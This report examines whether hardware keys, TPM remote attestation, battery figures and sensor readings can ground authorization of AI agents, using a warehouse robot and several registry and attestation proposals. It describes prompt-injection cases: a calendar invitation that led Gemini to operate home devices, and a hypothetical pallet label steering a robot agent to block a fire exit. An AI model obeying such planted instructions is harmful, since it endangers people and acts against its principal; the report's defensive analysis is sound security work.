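# Hardware identity, resource limits and sensor readings as grounds for authorizing AI agents

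## What authorization needs and what hardware can tell it

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, services or machines. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to read, an agent can send a payment, change a file or turn a machine's wheels. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual cycle. The agent takes in instructions, fetches further context from other resources, processes the results, perhaps acts on them, and returns a response. It goes back to the underlying model as often as the task requires. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

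Authorization is the decision, made before an agent's action takes effect, about whether the agent may carry it out. Hardware could supply some of the facts for this decision, such as which device sent the request, what software the device runs, how much charge its battery holds, and what its sensors measure. Companies have long used facts of this kind to decide which laptops may join a network. It is much less settled whether these facts can support a decision about what an agent may do, especially when the agent moves something heavy near people.

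### Who is asking, and whether they may

Authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorization determines whether the request may go ahead. A guard who recognises an employee has authenticated her but still doesn't know whether she may open the safe. NIST's *Glossary* for its digital identity guidelines describes authentication as proof that a claimant possesses and controls something tied to an account, such as a password or a key. It describes authorization as "a decision to grant access", which software typically makes by evaluating attributes of the requester. A draft of NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* calls the two "discrete functions" for both devices and users.

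The gap between the two is wider with agents than with people or ordinary programs. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. The paper also shows that "the agent's identity" can mean the trained model, the configured agent (its standing instructions and the tools it may use), the process currently running on a particular machine, or the authority that a principal has delegated. Thousands of running processes may share one configuration, and anyone with the model's weights can start another copy. The paper concludes that nobody can enforce the uniqueness of an instance without tying it to hardware.

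Security engineers divide authorization among several components. NIST's *Glossary* for its guide to zero trust, an approach that trusts no user or device by default, describes a policy decision point, which decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point, which allows or blocks it accordingly. A policy information point supplies the facts, and any fact the policy uses is an authorization input. A well-written policy still gives wrong answers when its inputs are false, and a correct refusal has no effect if the agent can bypass the enforcement point.

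Many agents back their requests with a bearer token, a string of characters that works for whoever holds a copy. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for such tokens, specifies that every holder can use the token in the same ways, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. In its sample exchange the token lasts 3,600 seconds, so anyone who copies it during that hour has the agent's access for the rest of the hour. A valid token is evidence that a server issued it and that it has not expired, but it doesn't identify the program, machine or person presenting it.

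### Why the question has become practical

Agents already hold credentials, often insecurely. In NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo write that individuals commonly give agents their own personal and company credentials, and that developers leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. They add that such bearer tokens and fixed keys "do not prove identity". According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys.

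In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked whether agent identities should be tied to specific hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how anyone would enforce this. Their paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). There is no official answer yet. NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, summarises the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and is still soliciting more. Booth and colleagues suggest three use cases for the project, which are office work, security analysis and software deployment, and none of them needs a machine that moves.

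Such machines are nevertheless coming into use. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) reviews models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into trajectories and motor commands, and asks what evidence is needed before a machine may carry out a plausible proposal from such a model. *AI Security* (Kolhe, 2026) goes further and calls access management for agents that control physical systems a safety system in its own right. Kolhe works on agent products at the identity company Okta, and Or heads a company in this field, so both have something to gain from raising the alarm. Their technical claims don't depend on it, and Or's central example is simple enough to check by hand.

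### The hardware vocabulary

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. The hash of a program therefore serves as its fingerprint, which changes if even one instruction changes. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute over a message and that anyone with the matching public key can check. It shows who signed the message and that the message has not changed since. NIST notes that it does not protect against replay. If a robot signs "the aisle is clear" on Monday, someone can resend the message on Tuesday and the signature will still be valid.

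The usual defense against replay is a nonce, a value that the checking party sends and the signed reply must include. NIST's definition requires only that the value never repeat under the same key. If an attacker might collect signed replies in advance, the nonce should also be random so that nobody can guess it.

Signatures improve on bearer tokens because the private key never travels with the request, but a key in an ordinary file is still easy to copy. A hardware-bound key is a private signing key that a chip generates and is designed never to release. Software can ask the chip to sign but cannot read the key. The chip most often associated with such keys is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip or firmware component that holds keys and records which software the machine has loaded. It records measurements, which are hashes of code or configuration. According to a product security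 document in the sec-certs collection, the machine measures a component, sends the measurement to the TPM, and only then passes control to that component, which can measure the next. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor isolated from the operating system and the machine's operator, so that code inside it can keep secrets from both. In remote attestation, a device gives a distant party signed evidence of its state, such as these measurements.

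A chain of measurements begins with the root of trust, the component that everyone assumes behaves correctly because nothing beneath it can check it. NIST's *roots of trust* calls it "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". AKIT's *root of trust*, an entry in an Estonian glossary of security terms, repeats the international standard's definition, in which the component has to behave as expected because its misbehaviour cannot be detected. *What is Trusted Computing?* (Segall, 2012), a set of lecture slides, uses the industry standards body's definition of a trusted component as a predictable one, and adds that predictable does not mean good. Trust in this sense rests either on evidence, which attestation supplies, or on an unavoidable assumption.

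The case for making that assumption about hardware is that it is harder to tamper with than software. Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues (2022) argue in *Hardware-Enabled Security* that software and firmware give an attacker more to target and are relatively easy to modify, while a small fixed module at the base can start a series of checks that runs up to the application. They cover only servers in data centres and at the network's edge, but expect the practices to carry over to laptops, phones and connected devices.

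Prompt injection means planting text that an AI model takes for an instruction. The attacker may type it in directly or hide it in something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a label. Kolhe describes a demonstration from August 2025 in which researchers put instructions into a Google Calendar invitation. When Google's Gemini assistant read the calendar, it operated lights, shutters and a boiler. Attackers in such a case don't need to steal a key, because the agent uses its own.

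### A robot in a warehouse aisle

Suppose an agent running on a warehouse robot asks to drive down an aisle and set down a pallet while people may be nearby. The operator's policy grants the request only if it comes from this robot, the robot runs approved software, its battery holds enough charge for the job, the route stays inside the robot's permitted zone, and no person is within stopping distance. The decision point might be a server in the building. The enforcement point must be somewhere it can prevent the robot from moving, such as in a controller between the agent's planning software and the motors.

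Or works through a similar case, and the numbers show what the last condition involves. Let v be the robot's speed, τ the delay between sensing and braking, a the braking deceleration and m a safety margin. The stopping distance is then

D = vτ + v²/(2a) + m.

At 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, braking at 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, the three terms are 0.30, 0.45 and 0.20 metres, so D is 0.95 metres. The policy has to compare D with the measured clearance minus the possible error in that measurement. If something blocks part of the scanner's view and only 0.8 metres of clearance is reliable, the robot may not proceed at that speed, whatever confidence the model assigns to its plan. Besides refusing, Or's authorization function can modify the action, fall back to a safe behaviour or escalate to a human. Here it could lower the speed to 1.0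 metre per second, which reduces D to about 0.76 metres, within the reliable clearance.

The function has four arguments: the proposed action, the estimated state of the world, the constraints in force and the evidence for the estimate. It does not include the model's probability for the action. Or's minimal formal claim is that a high probability under the model does not imply authorization. The decision then depends on the state estimate and the evidence for it, which hardware might supply.

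### The argument in seven premises

For the operator to rest the decision on what the robot's hardware reports, all of the following have to be true.

1. The signing key belongs to one device and cannot leave it.
2. The device runs the software it reports.
3. The request comes from the agent running in that software, and is one that its principal allows.
4. The resource figures are true, and they limit what the agent can do.
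5. The sensor value came unaltered from the sensor.
6. The value is true of the world.
7. All this still holds when the robot acts.

If the premises are true, the policy uses facts about this request, this robot and this aisle, and the operator has grounds to authorize the request. A false premise removes those grounds but doesn't necessarily cause an accident. Or's definition of a silent failure likewise covers any authorization given on insufficient evidence, even if the aisle turns out to have been empty.

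If the key can be copied off the device, a signature shows only that the signer has a copy, so the key works much like a bearer token. A laptop in the car park could pass for the robot. The operator also could not trust signed reports of the robot's software or its distance from a person, because anyone with the key could forge them.

A genuine robot with a secure key may still run the wrong program. Its report could contain the hash of the approved planning software while its processor runs a version with the speed limit removed. Whoever altered the program can then falsify any battery level, position or distance that passes through it to the policy.

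The third premise fails in two ways. Another process on the same robot may get the chip to sign its request, so a request from the wrong program carries a valid signature from the right device. Or instructions planted on a pallet label may lead the right agent to send a request that its principal never wanted. None of the operator's five conditions concerns the agent's reasons, so an injected request to block a fire exit with a pallet would satisfy them all if the exit is in the zone, the battery is charged and nobody is in the way.

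Resource figures matter because the policy uses them in its calculations. If the battery holds less charge than its gauge shows, the robot may stop halfway down the aisle with its load raised. If worn brakes deliver half the assumed deceleration, the true stopping distance in Or's example is 1.40 metres, but the policy still allows only 0.95. Even accurate figures may not limit what the agent can do. An agent that can send orders to a second robot isn't limited by the charge in the first robot's battery.

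A sensor reading can have a genuine origin and still be false. Its origin is genuine if the value came unaltered from a particular sensor at a particular time, and it is true if it matches the physical world. If someone substitutes a number between the scanner and the decision point, the robot may drive at a person or stop for one who isn't there. Even when every signature is valid, the scanner may report three metres of open floor while a worker crouches behind a stack of boxes, where the beam doesn't reach.

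Premises that were true when the operator checked them can later become false. If a robot moving at 1.2 metres per second acts on a distance reading that is one second old, it has travelled 1.2 metres since the reading, which is more than its stopping distance, and a worker walking towards it has closed the gap further. The formula allows a quarter of a second between sensing and braking, with no allowance for a slow network or a queue at the server. The other inputs go out of date more slowly. For example, someone can replace software after the robot has reported it, and a principal can withdraw permission while the pallet is on its way.

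## Device identity: keys held in hardware

A key produces the same signatures whether it is stored in a chip or in a file, so the warehouse operator cannot tell from a signed request where the robot's key is kept. The operator needs separate evidence that the key belongs to one device and cannot leave it, and that evidence usually starts with the chip's maker.

### How a TPM shows that a key is inside it

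A TPM has an endorsement key, a key pair that the chip derives from a secret seed. The manufacturer signs a certificate for the public half, which anyone can check against the manufacturer's published root key. The endorsement key can normally only decrypt, so the chip creates another pair, the attestation key, for signing. Nobody has certified this second key yet. A dishonest owner could generate a key in software, send it along with a genuine endorsement certificate, and claim that both keys are in the same chip.

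*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) describes a short exchange that exposes this trick. The exchange is part of a proposal for registering AI agents and robots, in which an organisation called a registrar enrols each device.

1. The device reads the endorsement certificate from its TPM, has the TPM create an attestation key, and sends the registrar the certificate and a public description of the new key.
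2. The registrar checks the certificate against the manufacturer's root key and confirms that no other identity already uses this endorsement key.
3. The registrar encrypts a secret so that only this TPM can recover it, and only if the TPM also holds the attestation key.
4. The device has its TPM decrypt the secret and sends the result back.
5. If the secret matches, the registrar issues a certificate for the attestation key.

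The encryption in step 3 links the two keys. Each key in a TPM has a name, which is a hash of its public description, including attributes such as whether the key may leave the chip. The registrar encrypts a random value r to the endorsement key and then encrypts the secret under

k = KDF(r, name of the attestation key),

where KDF is a key derivation function, a one-way function that turns one secret into another. The TPM recovers r with its private endorsement key, but it computes k only for a key that it actually holds. If the attestation key is really in a file, the TPM has no such key and will not release the secret. Nor can the owner load the file's key into the TPM and pass it off as native, because TPMs refuse to mark an imported key as one that can never leave. The registrar does have to check for that mark.

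Drake replaced this exchange in October 2026. In the new version, the registrar writes the commands that create both keys, and the TPM authenticates its responses with a secret that only the holder of the endorsement key can recover. Registrars may also now accept only one particular RSA endorsement key from each TPM. A TPM commonly carries certified endorsement keys for several algorithms, and if registrars accepted any of them, the owner of one chip could enrol once per key.

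Even then, the registrar depends on the manufacturer to certify only genuine chips and keep no copies of their secrets, and on the chip to withstand attempts to extract the key.

### Enclaves, DICE and physical unclonable functions

Phones and many laptops keep hardware-bound keys in a secure enclave, an isolated processor or processor mode. Some vendors let outsiders verify that a key is held there. Apple's App Attest service, for example, supplies a signed statement that a server can check against Apple's root key. Where no such service exists, Drake allows trust on first use, in which the registrar accepts whatever key the device first presents and afterwards checks that the same key comes back. The registrar can then recognize a returning key holder, but Drake points out that a software key could produce exactly the same messages, so the registrar can't tell whether an enclave was ever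 involved. The owner of an enclave can also generate new keys at will, so a new key isn't evidence of a new phone.

Sensors, motor controllers and other cheap parts often have no room for a TPM. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a scheme from the industry body behind the TPM, needs only a secret in the chip and a small piece of fixed logic. When the chip starts, that logic computes

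CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(L₀)).

When a device starts, its hardware computes a secret called the compound device identifier (CDI). It does this by applying HMAC, a keyed hash function, to the unique device secret (UDS) and a hash of L₀, the first changeable code to load. The hardware then blocks access to the UDS until the next restart. L₀ derives the device's identity key from the CDI. It also hashes the next program, derives a fresh secret for that program from the CDI and the hash, and erases its own secret before handing over control.

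If malware replaces L₀, the hash changes and so does the CDI, so the malware cannot reproduce the device's old key. A TPM's attestation key, by contrast, stays the same when someone alters the machine's software. But a legitimate update to L₀ also changes the device's identity, so manufacturers keep this layer small and avoid changing it. The basic scheme also passes the derived keys through ordinary processor memory, so keeping them on the device depends on L₀ erasing them properly. This is a weaker guarantee than a separate chip offers.

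A physical unclonable function (PUF) supplies the chip secret itself. When a common type of memory powers up, each cell settles at 0 or 1 according to tiny accidental differences between its transistors. The pattern differs from chip to chip but stays nearly the same each time one chip starts. "Nearly" is a problem, because a key with one wrong bit is useless. The usual remedy is an error-correcting code. At the factory the chip reads its pattern w, picks a random codeword c, and stores

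h = w ⊕ c,

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ. Later the chip reads a slightly different pattern w′ and computes w′ ⊕ h, which equals c with errors exactly where w′ departs from w. The code corrects these errors, provided there aren't too many, and the chip recovers c, then w = c ⊕ h, and finally the key as a hash of w. Someone who reads h learns too little to reconstruct w if the pattern is random enough.

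The advantage of a PUF is that no key exists in the chip while the power is off. Once derived, the key needs the same protection as any other. A PUF also gives a stranger no reason to trust the resulting public key, so the manufacturer still has to certify it or the buyer has to record it in person, as the warehouse operator can do when a robot arrives.

### From a key to a credential

Services rely on certificates to avoid repeating a TPM exchange with every visitor. Many websites obtain their certificates through the Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME) protocol. A site typically shows that it controls a domain name by publishing a random value chosen by the certification authority. An extension called ACME device attestation uses evidence from hardware instead. The device requests a certificate for an identifier such as its serial number, and the authority replies with a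 random challenge. The device's hardware then produces a signed attestation that covers the challenge, the identifier and a new key. The authority checks the signature chain up to the manufacturer, confirms that the certificate request uses the same key, and issues the certificate.

Manufacturers' attestations come in different formats. *PKIX Key Attestation* (Ounsworth, Fiset and colleagues, 2025) proposes a vendor-neutral format that an applicant could use to show a certificate authority that a key has the hardware protection the certificate requires. Drake calls ACME device attestation "close prior art" for his registry, but says that his registry identifies an agent, which may outlive its device and move to another, rather than the device itself.

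A hardware-bound key can also make a stolen access token useless. In the scheme Drake set out in May, the registrar writes a hash of the device's public key into each token. To use the token, the agent must connect over mutual TLS, a form of the web's standard encryption in which the client proves it holds a private key. The server compares the hash of the client's public key with the hash in the token. Someone who copies the token from a log file cannot complete the connection, because the private key is still in the chip. Drake suggests that tokens expire within five minutes, and each new token requires a new signature from the hardware.

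This protection works only if the server makes the comparison on every authenticated request. A server that skips it is treating the token as a bearer token. The May draft also makes an exception for agents that send requests faster than their hardware can sign them. When such an agent signs each request separately instead of using mutual TLS, it may use a software key that the hardware has certified for up to an hour. A thief who copies both this key and a current token can act from any machine until the token expires, or longer if he can keep stealing new tokens.

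### Whether N identities require N devices

In a Sybil attack, one person creates many identities to outvote, flood or deceive a system that assumes they are separate. Drake claimed in April 2026 that "creating N fake identities requires purchasing N physical devices". The claim depends on a rule that a device may only ever back one identity in a given registry, even after that identity is retired.

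The registry proposal is an Internet-Draft, not a standard. Anyone may submit a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and a draft lapses after six months unless its author renews it. The October version is an individual submission that no publication stream has taken up. Drake aimed for the standards track in April but had changed the intended status to experimental by May. He is affiliated with 1id.com, a registrar that had little more than 20 test identities in May, and the two services he lists as accepting them belong to the same company.

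In a companion proposal for signing automated email, *Hardware Attestation for Email Sender Verification*, Drake (2026) estimates that a hardware-backed identity costs $20 to $2,000 and a phone-verified one costs 1 to 10 cents. At those prices, a million identities would cost at least $20 million with hardware and at most $100,000 with phone numbers.

The hardware requirement fails to deter an attack that pays, which happens when vT > p, where p is the price of a device, v is the daily income from one identity and T is the number of days before services block it. A spammer who earns 50 cents a day from each identity needs 40 days to recover the price of a $20 security token, but only about five hours to recover a 10-cent phone verification. The requirement therefore works well against bulk abuse that earns little per identity, but does little against someone who invents 100 suppliers to win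 a $50,000 contract, since the tokens for all 100 cost $2,000.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker has to buy every device. A company with 10,000 laptops already owns about as many TPMs, and a criminal who controls other people's computers can use theirs. In the March email draft, one device may enrol with several independent issuers, so using five would cut the price of an identity from $20 to $4. A service that sees the hardware's fingerprint can tell that these identities share a device. Drake's October registry addresses the problem by keeping a single worldwide index.

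Virtual TPMs let one device hold any number of identities. A virtual TPM is software that behaves like the chip for a virtual machine, and the operator of the host computer can create thousands of them. Virtual TPMs also weaken the premise about keys, because they depend on the operator to isolate their keys. Drake puts them in a lower tier and does not claim that they are scarce for the operator. But registrars have to classify them correctly, and in May Drake's own list of test identities put a VMware virtual TPM in the top tier, contrary to his rules. In October he conceded that the central index catches a fingerprint reported twice but not one that a registrar has made up. A dishonest registrar can therefore present any number of software keys as hardware keys.

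Renting hardware makes a short burst of abuse cheaper but doesn't help anyone build a lasting collection of identities. If an hour on a server with its own physical TPM costs $1, a thousand identities for an hour cost $1,000, compared with $20,000 for a thousand of the cheapest tokens. When the lease ends, the key stays in the server. The renter can keep the identity only by adding another device to it beforehand, and that device can't back any other identity.

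Honest tenants also face a problem under the October rules, because a TPM can re-create the same attestation key from its seed at any time. Drake writes that control of an enrolled key "follows its hardware". The next customer with access to the TPM could sign as the previous customer, unless the previous customer had disabled the key first. Even if the key had been disabled, the chip could never again support a top-tier identity for anyone else.

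One device can also run many agents. A server's TPM normally supports one top-tier identity, however many agents the server hosts. If the agents share it, the number of identities doesn't indicate the number of agents. If each agent needs its own, the owner has to plug in a physical token for every additional agent.

By October, Drake had narrowed the claim to certified physical TPMs and tokens. He now writes that the system relies on identities being costly and accountable, "not on a fixed ratio of identities to devices". This position is easier to defend, and it matters mainly to services open to strangers. The warehouse operator knows how many robots it owns and can keep its own list of their keys.

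### The privacy objection

An endorsement key normally lasts as long as the chip. If a device shows it to a bank, a pharmacy and an employer, they can compare records and discover they are dealing with the same device. Drake accepts this privacy objection for people. He warns that the hardware fingerprint would identify a sender's device in every message and context, and he forbids mail programs designed for people from turning on direct attestation by default.

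Drake takes the opposite view for agents. In May he argued that the reasons for letting people use pseudonyms, such as autonomy and freedom of expression, do not apply to non-human actors, and that a permanent identity makes agents accountable. The argument is weak for an agent that serves one person, because its principal has a privacy interest even if the agent does not. If the agent books a clinic appointment and writes to a divorce lawyer, its permanent identifier links the two and exposes the principal.

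A device can use a different attestation key for each service and show its endorsement key only to the registrar, so that services have no common key to compare. The registrar can still link the keys, and the user has to trust it not to. Drake requires registrars to delete records of token issuance within 24 hours. He also allows selective disclosure, in which an agent reveals one signed claim, such as its hardware tier, and hides its identifier. A service that learns only the tier cannot tell whether ten requests came from ten devices or from one.

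Direct anonymous attestation can answer that question without a permanent identifier. An issuer checks the device once and certifies a secret f inside it without learning f. For a service named b, the device computes the pseudonym

P = H(b)^f

in a mathematical group where nobody can feasibly work back from P to f. It also gives a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the service that the issuer has certified f but reveals nothing else about it. The device always has the same pseudonym at the same service, so the service can limit each device to one account. Two services see unrelated pseudonyms and cannot match them, even with the issuer's help. If f ever leaks, services can compute the pseudonyms that belong to it and refuse them.

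A service can therefore stop one device from posing as many without using a permanent global identifier. Drake also wants an agent's reputation to follow it from one service to the next, which unlinkable pseudonyms prevent. A global identifier is better if the benefit of tracking bad agents everywhere outweighs the loss of privacy for the people whom ordinary agents serve. This conflict hardly arises for the robot, since its operator owns it and wants to recognise it.

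### What a valid device signature proves

An operator can enroll the robot's attestation key on delivery and send a fresh nonce for each request. As long as nobody has extracted the key, a valid signature over the nonce and the request shows that the robot's chip signed the request after the operator sent the nonce. A laptop in the car park would need the robot's chip to sign for it. A certified physical TPM can therefore satisfy the premise about the key.

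The operator should check the device's key as well as the agent's registered identity, because Drake lets several devices share one identity. His March draft includes two emails from the same agent, one signed with a TPM and the other sent from a different machine with a USB security key. A backup token kept in an office safe could likewise sign as the robot from any computer. An agent can permanently lock its identity to one device, but if that device fails, nobody can use the identity again. In May Drake advised against the lock for industrial vehicles and medical robots, but in October he suggested that an authority might require it for surgical robots.

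The key also identifies only the chip, not the robot it is installed in. If a mechanic moves the circuit board to another robot, the key goes with it, even though that robot may have worse brakes.

The signature also does not show where the chip is. In May Drake proposed to prove that two devices were close together by having both sign the same nonce within 365 milliseconds. A signal in optical fibre covers about 73,000 kilometres in that time, nearly twice the circumference of the Earth, so devices on different continents might pass the test. By October Drake had dropped the claim and written that joint signatures prove nothing about distance.

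Drake made a similar correction to the email proposal. In March he wrote that a signature would verify that a message was composed on a device with genuine security hardware. In April he wrote that attestation proves that the hardware is present, not where the message was composed. Another computer can write the request and pass it to the robot for signing, and the signature doesn't show which program on the robot called the chip or whether anyone has altered that program.

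## Platform state: how remote attestation works

Remote attestation lets the operator check whether someone has altered the planning program. Other code on the robot records each program before it starts. The program may still behave incorrectly afterwards, but it cannot remove the record. The operator can't rely on the version number the program reports, since an altered program can return the old one.

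### Roles and messages

The usual vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), which the Internet Engineering Task Force issued as RFC 9334. It is an informational document rather than a standard, and it leaves message formats to other documents. In one use case, similar to the warehouse case, a device asks to control dangerous physical equipment, and the equipment accepts commands only from requesters that comply with its policy.

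The device is the attester. It sends a verifier evidence, which is a set of claims about its own state. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values, the values an approved device should report. The verifier also needs endorsements, in which a manufacturer vouches for things the device cannot show by itself, such as that the device's signing key is inside a chip. The verifier then gives an attestation result to the relying party, which applies its own policy to decide whether to grant authorization. In the warehouse, the robot is the attester, the TPM's maker is the endorser, and the supplier of the planning software provides reference values. The operator's server can be both verifier and relying party.

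Separating these two roles is useful in larger installations because evidence varies by manufacturer, and a verifier can convert it into signed results in a common format. If the warehouse has robots from four manufacturers, one verifier has to interpret four kinds of evidence, and each motor controller only has to check the verifier's signature. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the robot carries the result and can present it to several relying parties. In their background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and forwards it to the verifier. The passport model requires fewer messages, but the relying party has to decide how old a result it will accept.

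Birkholz and colleagues count a TPM and the code that sends it measurements together as the attesting environment, because the TPM only stores what that code sends. They also warn against treating a manufacturer's endorsement as permission. A company may want only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. So the warehouse operator needs its list of enrolled keys even if it also checks the software.

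*The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025; RFC 9711) defines a format that can carry evidence and results. Its simplest example contains a nonce, a device identifier, a manufacturer's number, a software name and a version. The software name is free text, so a careful policy would instead use the "measurements" claim, which contains what processes on the device found when they examined its software. The "manifests" claim contains the software maker's description of what it shipped.

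A token can also report the result of comparing each measurement with its reference value as success, failure, not run or absent. A policy that refused only on failure would accept a robot whose check had crashed before finishing. Lundblade and colleagues set no minimum security for devices that use the token format, so an attester may protect its key with only ordinary software.

### Measured boot on three components

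The TPM keeps measurements in platform configuration registers. Software cannot write a chosen value into one of them. It can only extend the register, which replaces the old value R with

R′ = H(R ‖ m),

where m is the new measurement, ‖ joins two strings end to end, and H is a hash function. Apart from a reset, extending is the only way to change a register, as the firmware company 3mdeb (2020) explains in a post on debugging measured boot.

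Suppose the robot loads a bootloader, then an operating system kernel, then the planning program, with measurements m₁, m₂ and m₃. Fixed code in the robot's read-only memory measures the bootloader and extends the register before running it. The bootloader does the same for the kernel, and the kernel for the planning program. Starting from zero, the register takes the values

R₁ = H(0 ‖ m₁), R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ m₂), R₃ = H(R₂ ‖ m₃).

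A toy function can replace H to show the effect. It multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. In this example, the three measurements are 12, 45 and 30.

| What the robot loads | After first | After second | After third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved sequence: 12, 45, 30 | 12 | 28 | 24 |
| Altered kernel: 12, 46, 30 | 12 | 29 | 31 |
| Kernel and planner swapped: 12, 30, 45 | 12 | 13 | 35 |

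The altered kernel changes every later value, even though the planning program is the approved one. The swap also changes the final value, whereas a plain sum of the measurements would be 87 either way. Order matters because a safety monitor that starts after the planning program cannot watch it from the beginning and may act too late.

The real function has to be a cryptographic hash because an altered kernel could defeat the toy one. By the time the altered kernel runs, the bootloader has already recorded it and the register is at 29. If the kernel then reports a false measurement for the planning program, 23 instead of 30, the register ends at the approved 24. With a real hash function, the kernel can still report a false measurement, but to reach the approved R₃ it would have to find a value x for which H(R₂′ ‖ x) equals R₃, where R₂′ is the register's value after the altered kernel is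 recorded, and nobody can feasibly do that.

The code in read-only memory is the root of trust here. An altered version could report the approved measurements no matter what it loaded, so the operator has to trust the manufacturer's assurances about this code.

Real machines record far more than three components. *PCR Boot Events*, a page in the documentation of the open-source network security project strongSwan, lists the log of one Ubuntu computer, in which 136 events went into the registers. A final register value can show that something differs but not what, so the device sends the log as well. The verifier recalculates the register values from the log and checks that they match the ones the TPM signed. If an attacker has edited the log, they won't match. If they do match, the verifier can examine the entries one by one and accept, for instance, any of three approved kernel versions.

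### From nonce to verdict

When the robot asks to enter the aisle, a full exchange runs as follows.

1. The operator's server sends the robot a fresh nonce. The token format of Lundblade and colleagues requires at least 64 bits of randomness.
2. The robot passes the nonce to its TPM and requests a quote, which is a signed statement covering the current register values and the nonce.
3. The TPM signs the quote with its attestation key, and the robot returns it with the boot log.
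4. The verifier checks the signature against the key that the operator enrolled, and checks that the nonce is the one it sent.
5. The verifier recalculates the registers from the log and compares the entries with its reference values.
6. The verifier issues an attestation result, and the decision point considers it along with the battery level, the zone and the clearance.

Under RFC 9334 the relying party assumes by default that the attester does not comply. If the quote never arrives, the robot doesn't move.

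The nonce shows that the signature is new, but not when the robot made the measurements. A robot that started on Monday and answers on Friday sends Monday's measurements with Friday's signature. If an attacker broke into the running planning program on Wednesday through a memory-handling error, the boot registers would be unchanged. Premise 2 is that the device *runs* the software it reports, but measured boot shows only that it *loaded* that software when it last started. Repeated measurement can reduce this gap but not eliminate it, since the device may also change just after the quote.

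### Confidential virtual machines and GPUs

In the TPM design, the relying party has to trust the chip's maker, the code that makes the first measurement, and all software that can alter the agent. This includes the kernel, which can rewrite the planning program's memory at any time. That may be acceptable for a robot that the operator owns and keeps in its own building. But if the agent's model is too large for the robot, it may run on a rented server, where the cloud provider's hypervisor, the software that runs customers' virtual machines, can also alter the agent.

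AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a virtual machine from the hypervisor. Both encrypt the machine's memory and let it attest to a distant party. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer from the company Confidential.ai, which makes attestation tools, describes the AMD design in detail. A separate processor on the chip builds a launch digest D as it loads each page of memory:

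D′ = SHA-384(D, hash of the page, address, page type, permissions).

SHA-384 is a standard hash function. As with a TPM register, changing one byte or the loading order changes the digest, and so does loading the same page at another address. The digest typically covers the virtual machine's firmware, its kernel, a small initial file system, the kernel's start-up options and the processor's initial state. It excludes disks that the machine opens later and anything it downloads. A model's weights are normally loaded in one of those ways, so a matching launch digest may not show which model the agent uses.

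The virtual machine can add 64 bytes of its choice to the attestation report. If it adds a hash of the public key for its encrypted connection, the robot can confirm that the connection ends inside the attested machine. The verifier follows a chain of certificates from the chip's signing key to AMD's root key and checks the signature. It then has to check the report's contents, including the launch digest, the minimum firmware version, the 64 bytes, and whether debugging is off. Asad and colleagues stress that a valid signature shows only that the report came from genuine AMD hardware, which an attacker can also rent.

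The relying party still has to trust AMD's manufacturing, its handling of root keys and the security processor's firmware. It must also trust whoever houses the server not to attack the chip physically. In a public cloud, that usually means trusting the technicians of the same company whose hypervisor the design treats as hostile. Researchers have extracted the secret behind the signing keys on one generation of these chips. The provider can also switch off the virtual machine at any time, so the robot needs a safe response to losing contact with its model.

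Intel's TDX relies more on a single program than AMD's design does. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (Weerasena, Das and Mishra, 2026), one of whose authors works for AMD, describes the TDX Module as privileged firmware that handles every sensitive operation between the hypervisor and the protected machine, whereas AMD divides this work between hardware checks and its security processor. A relying party that accepts TDX evidence therefore depends on the correctness of the module's code as well as on Intel's chips and certificates. The paper mentions a Google review that considered 81 possible avenues of attack on TDX and confirmed 10 flaws. TDX also gives the virtual machine registers that it can extend after launch, much like those of a TPM, and software could use them to record a model when it loads.

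Large models do most of their calculations on graphics processors (GPUs), which are outside the main processor's protected memory. Nvidia's H100 can attest to its own state by signing a report about its firmware and settings with a key that Nvidia has certified. Software in the confidential virtual machine checks this report before sending the GPU any weights or prompts. The relying party therefore has to trust Nvidia as well as AMD or Intel, and also the software that checks the GPU. The launch digest can cover that software if it is part of the initial image. The GPU's report identifies the device and its firmware, but not the model it is running.

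### Tying an agent's action to the machine's state

None of this evidence shows what the agent did. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tried to combine it with a record of the agent's actions. An agent's software can keep a signed record of each action, who authorized it and how it turned out. But the same software writes every entry, so if someone has swapped the model or disabled a safety filter, the record can be perfectly signed and still misleading. Sokolov compares the software's record to a logbook kept by an aircraft's crew, and hardware evidence to a flight recorder sealed by the manufacturer.

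Sokolov ran the experiment on one workstation with swtpm, a program that emulates a TPM. A simulated boot extended four registers, the fourth with a made-up digest in place of a real model measurement. He then wrote an artificial action record, hashed its outcome, and included that hash and a fresh nonce in the quote that the emulated TPM signed. A simple verifier checked the signature, the nonce and the outcome hash, and compared the registers with a saved good state.

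| Case | What Sokolov presented | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Good registers and a fresh nonce | Attested |
| B | A different digest in the model's register | Contested: the signature is valid but the registers don't match |
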